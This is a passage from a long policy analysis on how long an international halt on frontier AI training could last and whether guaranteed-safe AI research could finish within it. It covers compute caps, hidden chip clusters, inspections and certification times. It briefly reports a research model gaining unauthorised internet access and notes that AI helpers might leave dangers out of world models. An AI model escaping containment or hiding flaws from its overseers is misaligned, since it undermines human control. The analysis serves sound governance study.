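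The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970 and has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too. The world has survived those failures, but MIRI thinks one country building superintelligence could be as dangerous as a full nuclear war, so an AI agreement would have to be much closer to perfect.

### OpenAI's eleven days

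The only AI pause with clear dates in 2026 was voluntary and short. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop the output of a training job within 35 seconds of an order.

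OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company can stop and restart its most important work at short notice, but it provides very little evidence about treaties. OpenAI chose the pause itself, could end it at any time, and lost at most eleven days to its competitors. Governments negotiating a halt would have to give up far more, for much longer, and rely on each other's promises.

### Where the talks stand in December 2026

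No government has announced negotiations on a halt. After a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should be kept under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Voice of America reported in November that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. The two governments have not put that agreement in a written statement.

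The UK wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the UK's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. None of these aims would stop anyone from training a stronger model. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

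Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain will need the United States and China to join. The Greek news site Enikos summarises a Politico report in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), describing American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable.

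These talks could still prepare the way for a halt. MIRI suggests starting with a joint declaration by American and Chinese leaders, followed by secure communication between officials, confidential reports on powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel resembles one of the early steps, but reaching a verified halt from there could take years. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the first START treaty in 1991.

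NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence think tank, argues that arms control is the wrong model for AI. It says governments can't count and cap AI like a class of weapons, because AI is a general technology and countries compete over chips, factories and talent. It also says China has an interest in slowing everyone else because it is behind in important areas. The first objection applies well to software, but inspectors can count chips and visit factories, and MIRI's plan relies on them doing so. The second objection would make it harder to win support for an agreement in Washington, but it also gives China a reason to sign.

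### How better algorithms weaken a computing cap

MIRI cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. A halt that limited only computing power would therefore get weaker every year.

Suppose a dangerous AI system would take F operations to train with today's methods, and an agreement bans training runs above C. If the operations needed fall by a factor of g each year, the ban stops being sufficient after

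ln(F / C) / ln(g) years.

The table uses MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations and gives three possibilities for F, because nobody knows its true value. "Half speed" and "quarter speed" mean that limits on research make a year's progress take two and four years, respectively.

| Operations a dangerous system would need today | Normal progress | Half speed | Quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 4 years | 8 years | 17 years |
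| 10²⁸ | 8 years | 17 years | 34 years |
| 10³⁰ | 13 years | 25 years | 50 years |

A higher cap would shorten the halt. Keep the Future Human proposes a limit of 10²⁷, a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and that difference equals about six years of progress at the normal rate.

Negotiators could lower the cap every year to compensate, and MIRI's draft has a procedure for that. But after ten years at the normal rate, the cap would have to be about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 chip could reach in less than ten hours. Inspectors would have to monitor individual chips, and eventually home computers. MIRI doubts this would be possible and thinks it would be wrong even if it were.

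Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a halt would take about two years off the figures in the first column. A completely different way of building AI might need so little computing that the cap would not limit it.

The threefold estimate also comes from research published in 2024. AI now does more of the work of AI research, and the British Prime Minister warned in November 2026 that AI development may soon involve little or no human work. The "normal" rate could therefore be too slow for a halt that begins in 2027 or later.

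MIRI's draft mainly restricts training because MIRI assumes a halt would start before any model could do much AI research by itself. If such a model already existed, MIRI says, an agreement would also have to control how people used it, which would require more intrusive inspections.

### Limits on research

MIRI wants to slow this erosion by banning research that makes general AI more capable. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the necessary skills. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list. That number of people is manageable, but researchers can hide ideas more easily than buildings, and can test some ideas on a small computer.

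In the discussion under the announcement of AI Futures Project's scenario, one critic thought that data-centre limits would fail because researchers would eventually publish an algorithm that could run superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic wanted governments to restrict the sharing of new AI ideas, as they have restricted military radar research since the Second World War.

One of the scenario's authors replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety arguments. Another participant objected that if American and Chinese officials both learned of a very efficient algorithm, each government could run superintelligence without the other knowing. The critic conceded that this would still be terrible, but thought the delay before such an algorithm appeared was worth having.

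Another commenter was more optimistic about computing limits, and thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power, so a cap would slow that progress too. If a halt removed all of that 90%, the 8 years in the table would become about 84. That figure is surely too high, since the commenter cited no evidence and a halt would begin with millions of chips already in use. Still, the argument is a good reason not to treat the first column as a forecast. A different commenter estimated that tight limits on the supply of chips could "in many worlds" gain 15 to 30 years without stopping algorithmic research, but didn't show a calculation.

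### Hidden and scattered chips

A cap on training also depends on knowing where the chips are. MIRI would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a monitored building. Sixteen of these chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about four years at half speed to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. That is slow enough to be fairly safe at first, but after five years of normal algorithmic progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in six days.

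At the same speed, a larger hidden cluster of 10,000 H100 chips would pass the limit in a little over two days and could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If a dangerous system needs 10²⁸ operations with today's methods, a country with this cluster could build one after about four years of normal progress, compared with eight for a country that obeyed the limit. If research moved at half speed, the four years would become about eight.

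At 2025 prices those 10,000 chips would cost a little over $300 million, which many governments could afford. They would be harder to hide than to buy, because they would need several megawatts of electricity and a cooling system. MIRI wants intelligence agencies to combine purchase records, electricity use, satellite images and tips from employees. Inspectors could also demand entry to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve every inspection unanimously. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own site, which would look suspicious but would not reveal what was inside.

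Countries outside the agreement also limit how long a halt could last. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach today's frontier, not the further time needed to build superintelligence.

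Several technical measures could make an agreement last longer. Chips could have locks that require regular approval from more than one country, or each side could have a switch that permanently disables the other's clusters. Countries could also keep important data centres on neutral territory. MIRI's basic draft leaves out these measures. A stronger option is to remove AI chips and the factories that make them. A cheating country could then need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would also lose existing AI.

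Under the AI 2040 plan, each side could destroy the other's computing power but would lose its own by doing so. A critic argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan has almost no procedure for deciding which uses of that computing power are allowed. The gap is serious because governments would quarrel about permitted uses long before they wanted to destroy each other's data centres.

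One of the scenario's authors estimates a roughly 35–40% risk that an international slowdown or pause would collapse or become badly impaired within five years, and stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. Collapse accounts for about half of that risk. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the total would reach about 60% over ten years, although the author doesn't make that extrapolation. A halt might become more stable as inspectors gained experience, or less stable as chips spread and algorithms improved.

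### The plausible range

| Length of halt | Evidence | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | OpenAI's pause | One company's decision |
| About 6 months | MIRI's estimate for the United States pausing alone | One government able to stop its own companies |
| 2–3 years | The test moratorium and the Iran deal, plus MIRI's estimate for an American–Chinese halt without global enforcement | An agreement between the main rivals, even with weak inspection or shaky political support |
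| About 5 years | The formal term of SALT I and the upper end of Plan S's minimum | Continued interest in a follow-up agreement |
| 10–15 years | New START, although Russia suspended it after 12 years | Regular inspections and slower algorithmic progress |
| 20 years or more | The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the aims of *A Narrow Path* | Near-global membership, control of chips and lasting limits on research |

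The most direct evidence is for a halt of two to three years, because rivals have kept agreements for that long under poor conditions. There are only a few such cases, and none involved AI. Arms control offers precedents for ten to fifteen years, but missiles, unlike AI systems, do not become three times easier to build every year. A halt of that length would require either that research be effectively limited or that a dangerous system need far more computing power than is available today.

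The evidence on whether a halt could last 20 years or more comes mainly from treaties on weapons, which are easier to count than algorithms, and from plans that no government has adopted. Such a halt may be possible, but negotiators would have to keep renewing political support for it through several changes of government. The Iran deal failed after little more than two years because it lost political support when a government changed.

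## Whether the work would fit inside a halt

The table compares the three targets with five possible lengths of halt, assuming that researchers start from nothing on the first day and get as much help from AI as predicted in the plans.

| Target | Best available duration | A few weeks | Six months | Three years | Ten years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | About 3.5 years, the planned length of ARIA's programme | Does not fit: shorter than one of ARIA's eight-week software cycles | Does not fit: enough for a few software components | Does not fit: about six months too short | Fits: the plan could take almost three times as long | Fits: leaves room for longer delays |
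| Sector deployment | No published estimate | Does not fit: nothing to deploy yet | Does not fit: nothing to deploy yet | Does not fit: the demonstration alone takes longer | Cannot be judged: depends on how long approval takes | Fits if the demonstration works: over 16 years left for approval and adoption |
| Society-wide defence | 5–10 years (Dalrymple) or 30–60 years (Leahy) | Does not fit: years of work needed | Does not fit: years of work needed | Does not fit: shorter than the most optimistic figure | Cannot be judged: the two figures disagree | Cannot be judged: the two figures disagree |

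ARIA's 3.5 years of work would produce demonstrations and tools, but would not yet protect society. The table omits the open agency roadmap's date of 2029 because that is when an international consortium should form, not when it should finish. For sector deployment, ARIA has published only aims, without calculations. It hoped that an operator would be using a verified system by 2028, and Dalrymple's 2024 thesis says more generally that ARIA's research could open up new safety and governance options in 3–10 years.

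Extending the halt would resolve some of the doubtful cases, but it would also carry risks. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the AI 2040 scenario by a writer who contributed to it, gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two. The scenario's forecasters expect inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to build AI that gave it a decisive advantage. The essay adds that the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic grows while people wait for AI that might help prevent them.

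### Work done before the halt

Researchers can start work before a halt. In his July 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said ARIA's theory work was going well and should lead to some useful tools by the end of 2027, although people could not try anything yet. If ARIA delivers those tools and a halt begins in January 2028, engineers could start on applications immediately. ARIA's cancelled plan gave the product teams about 17 months, so they could take twice that long and still finish a demonstration within three years.

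The same reasoning is much less reliable for society-wide defence. Dalrymple made his estimate of 5 to 10 years in 2022, which implies a date between 2027 and 2032. If that is taken literally, a halt that began in 2028 would need to last at most five years. But this assumes that the work has kept pace with the estimate since 2022, and none of the programmes has yet built a complete world model of even one electricity grid.

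A simple formula shows how much the early work could matter. Suppose the whole job takes D years, researchers have finished a share q of it before the halt, and the halt makes the rest take s times as long. The job fits into a halt of H years if

s × (1 − q) × D ≤ H.

With D = 10, a three-year halt is long enough only if at least 70% of the work is already done and the halt doesn't slow the rest. With 20% done, a ten-year halt is long enough if the remaining work takes no more than 1.25 times as long as it would without the halt.

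According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology for monitoring data centres under the AI 2040 plan would take one or two years to get ready. Researchers could use that time before the halt to finish languages and tools for guaranteed-safe AI, provided somebody pays for both the monitoring technology and this work.

### Limits on adding staff

Governments could try to shorten the work by hiring more people, but some steps depend on earlier ones. ARIA's original plan allowed roughly 27 months for theory, 27–30 months for the software based on it and 17 months for products built with that software. Done one after another, these stages would take about six years.

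ARIA fitted them into 3.5 years by letting them overlap, so if the theorists change a language late, the software teams may have to redo their work. One of the open questions Dalrymple listed was how each team could start as quickly as possible, and he suggested that a team could begin with a preliminary version of whatever it needed. He also moved the pilot studies from last to second in the funding order so that real users' needs could influence the tools.

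Suppose half of the six years' work can be shared among any number of people, and the other half must be done in sequence. Doubling the staff would reduce the total to 4.5 years, and ten times the staff would reduce it to 3.3, but no number of staff could bring it below three. The even split is only an assumption, but any large sequential share leads to a similar limit.

Larger teams also spend more time on coordination. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to agree on something, and 100 people form 4,950. ARIA planned quarterly workshops partly so that its teams could agree on a format for exchanging information.

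More staff would help most with the audit of scientific models that Dalrymple has in mind, because specialists could check many separate models at once. Training them would take time, though. If the number of formal methods experts started at 5,000, the upper limit of the 2006 estimate, and doubled every year, it would take a little over four years to reach 100,000. Scientists who only review models in their own field would presumably need less training.

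Narrowing the goal might save more time than adding staff. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Dalrymple suggests verifying that a highly automated factory produces only protective masks. Engineers would have to show that its robots can't make drones, for example, but they wouldn't need to prove that any genetic sequence is harmless. Combined with verified software, enough masks and clean-air systems could protect people against some of the worst attacks without anyone having to model all of biology.

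This is more promising than trying to predict everything a pathogen could do. Masks are also simple and easy to inspect, which partly answers the critic who asked how anyone could run a provably safe robot factory. But somebody would still have to model the factories' machines and software, build the factories, and distribute the masks. Dalrymple doesn't estimate how long that would take.

### Approval after the proof

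An operator would still need permission to use a system that had been proved safe. Aviation has long experience of approving complicated machines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says certifying a new type of aircraft usually takes five to nine years. The Boeing 787 took about eight. If a grid controller also needed five to nine years after a 3.5-year demonstration, the total would be 8.5 to 12.5 years, so the work might or might not fit inside the ten-year halt. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because much of an aircraft's certification happens while engineers are still designing and testing it.

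ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about possible collisions, is a closer comparison. Its designers calculated the warnings from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, which is something like a small world model. The FAA began the research in 2008, and the industry standard for the airliner version followed in 2018. That took ten years even though aviation had good models of its machines and a regulator used to checking them.

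Installation takes time too. In 1987 the US Congress ordered airlines to fit an earlier collision-avoidance system, TCAS, to their large aircraft, and it later extended the deadline to the end of 1993. Society-wide defence would require a similar effort in many industries at once, including in countries whose governments hadn't paid for the research.

Governments could speed up approval during a halt, but would have to be careful about which steps they skipped. Boeing's 737 MAX took about five years to certify as a change to an existing aircraft. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would correct a faulty automatic system within seconds. The pilots of two aircraft could not, and the crashes killed 346 people. The United States then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. A model of a power grid could contain a similar mistake about how quickly operators react.

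An operator could use a new controller sooner if it only gave advice. Ammann lists both planning tools that give certified recommendations and systems that act automatically as possible applications. She points out that a regulator needs good reason to believe a proof is about the system being installed, not another version. Advice would be a useful first step, but it wouldn't automatically protect against an attack that develops faster than people can respond.

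### The dependency problem

A halt might also slow the work that its supporters want it to make possible. The argument has four premises:

1. Guaranteed-safe AI needs very capable AI to write models and find proofs.
2. The AI available when the halt begins won't be capable enough.
3. The halt will stop developers from building better AI, and might withdraw the best existing models.
4. People can't make up for this within the halt by working without better AI.

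If all four premises are true, the work won't be finished in time. If the agreement also makes finishing the work a condition for ending the halt, governments will have to drop that condition or give up hope of resuming AI development.

The plans need capable AI. The open agency architecture relied on systems close to general AI, and in his 2024 thesis Dalrymple expected AI assistants at or near human level to help write the world models.

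The older essay *AI pause will likely backfire* raises a related objection about alignment research in general, which is that a pause would force researchers to test their ideas on "models like GPT-4 or weaker". The objection is somewhat weaker now because a halt that began today would leave researchers with much stronger models. But it could apply again if the problems that matter appear only in systems more capable than today's.

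#### Are the models of late 2026 good enough?

The software work may fit inside a halt. Ammann writes that AI can already program at superhuman levels in narrow settings, and current models can also write machine-checked proofs. *Provably Safe AI*, an essay on possible research projects, predicts that AI could soon turn a specification into verified control software in an afternoon, where a team might now spend a year designing, building and testing the system. Even if that comes true, somebody would first have to write an accurate specification, and the afternoon does not include that time.

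The evidence is weaker for physical systems. When ARIA cancelled its machine-learning team in 2025, Dalrymple expected many of the missing capabilities to arrive soon, which implies that some had not yet arrived. No published test shows that current models can write a world model of a power grid accurate enough for a safety proof.

In the hypothetical grid project from the section on proof costs, AI made proof 100 times faster and drafting 10 times faster, which made the whole project 2.3 times faster. If a halt removed the AI altogether, a project planned to take ten years with its help would take about 23.

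If the halt only froze the AI at that level, the loss could be small. Even instant proof and drafting would save only another 10% of the time, because decisions, measurement and audit would still take as long. But if better AI could halve the time for those tasks, a project that took ten years with its help would take about 18 with the frozen models. So the argument depends more on whether people could trust future AI with work they now do themselves than on whether it will be better at proofs.

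More capable AI helpers also bring new risks. A proof checker can reject a false proof, but it can't detect that an AI has left an important danger out of the world model. Ammann says the amount of help ARIA can get still depends on how aligned and reliable the models are, and considers it an open question whether they will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. Weaker models might therefore be more useful for some parts of the job, because people could check more of their output.

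#### Could negotiators exempt the helpers?

Negotiators could avoid part of the problem by allowing the tools that the work needs. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* proposes banning only the largest general models. MIRI's draft would restrict training more tightly but still allow existing models and narrow AI. Under either proposal, researchers could probably train a system that only searches for proofs.

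A system that helps write world models is harder to keep narrow, since it has to read scientific papers, interpret measurements and discuss a model with engineers. Training on proofs could also improve an AI's general reasoning. If AI companies train their next models on ARIA's tools, as ARIA hopes, that would make an inspector's job harder, because a company could train a more capable general model and describe the work as safety research.

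Exempting particular uses of existing AI models, such as drafting grid models in a monitored data centre, would be safer than exempting all training labelled as safety work. Researchers could keep using the models, but the models would not improve much. This would be enough for guaranteed-safe AI only if the models available at the start of the halt were already good enough to help with the work.

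#### Would a halt free people and chips?

A halt would end many jobs in AI development, and some of the researchers who lost them could move to safety work. If 10% of the 5,000 researchers in MIRI's estimate moved, that would add 500 people, compared with the 50 to 66 in the partial count of ARIA's staff. The work would still need grid engineers and other specialists, who are scarce for different reasons.

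Chips would also become available when large training runs stopped, although for a single grid they would probably help less than extra modellers.

The supply of chips creates another problem when the halt ends. One reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A* criticises the version of the plan that freezes AI but lets chip factories keep expanding, because development could then resume much faster than before. The reader would prefer to cut production and ban research into more efficient chips. That seems sensible, as long as researchers can still use enough existing chips for safety work.

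#### Slowing down instead

Some people want to avoid the dependency problem by slowing AI down without stopping it. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* (2026) proposes spreading as much progress as was made in 2025 over 5 to 10 years. Researchers would keep getting better models, and governments wouldn't have to choose the right moment to stop or resume.

At that rate, though, the better models might come too late. If building guaranteed-safe AI required help from models that were two years away at the 2025 pace, those models would take 10 to 20 years to arrive. The dependency argument, if correct, is therefore a reason to worry about a very large slowdown as well as a halt.

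A commenter replies that researchers have put very little effort into theoretical alignment, so they may be able to make progress with existing models. If they can't, the commenter says, governments could end the pause and let capabilities increase slowly. Another commenter compares current AI to propeller aircraft that people still don't know how to make safe, and sees little reason to move on to jets. The second commenter would halt progress until there was broad agreement that scientists understood the most powerful existing systems, then allow another step.

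That last suggestion could suit guaranteed-safe AI better than a steady slowdown or one long halt. Each step would provide stronger helpers, and people would have time to check their work before the next one. But governments would have to agree many times, instead of once, on when to proceed, and the work needed at each step might still take longer than they could maintain the agreement.

### What the halt would be for

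PauseAI proposes that development resume when building provably safe AI becomes possible, which makes guaranteed-safe AI central to its proposal. Dalrymple's dates support the case for more time. He said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that the work would already need to be ready to prevent anyone from deploying extremely dangerous superintelligence. He still considers the original plan technically feasible and thinks governments could easily coordinate if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more.

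Nobody knows when PauseAI's condition will be met, or whether it can be. A temporary halt could become permanent if governments demanded a proof that is impossible for any general AI system. Supporters can reply that a long delay is better than resuming while the danger remains, but they would then be defending an indefinite halt rather than time set aside for a known project.

Others think researchers should continue without waiting for an agreement, as ARIA now does. Dalrymple hopes that many aligned AI systems will use formal proofs to establish trust and work together against rogue ones. He expects the transition to be "weird and probably bad for a lot of people".

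This approach produces verified software, which is useful whether or not governments agree on anything, and it lets researchers use each new generation of models. But it relies on enough AI systems being trustworthy before the defences are ready, and guaranteed-safe AI was supposed to avoid relying on that. If AI development moves very quickly, even an efficient programme may not finish in time.

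One can support a halt without expecting guaranteed-safe AI to be its main result. Under the AI 2040 plan, expert-level AI systems would work on alignment in guarded data centres during the pause. Astral Codex Ten says this stage would last about ten years, although the dates in the essay allow only about five before the planned handover in 2040. In the best case, these systems would replace today's AI with more mathematical systems that people can prove things about. A proof might then come near the end of the halt, and would not be required before people start using advanced AI.

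*What happens after we stop AI* puts social reform ahead of technical research. It proposes using a halt to improve collective decisions and create new rights, such as the right to speak to a person when dealing with a large organisation. The essay compares stopping AI to putting out a house fire before deciding whether to use the stove again. If that comparison is right, a halt could be worthwhile even if every attempt at guaranteed-safe AI failed.

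The comparison makes it easier for people with different hopes for AI to support the same halt. It is less helpful to negotiators, because governments that give up a valuable technology will probably want to know before they sign how they can get it back.
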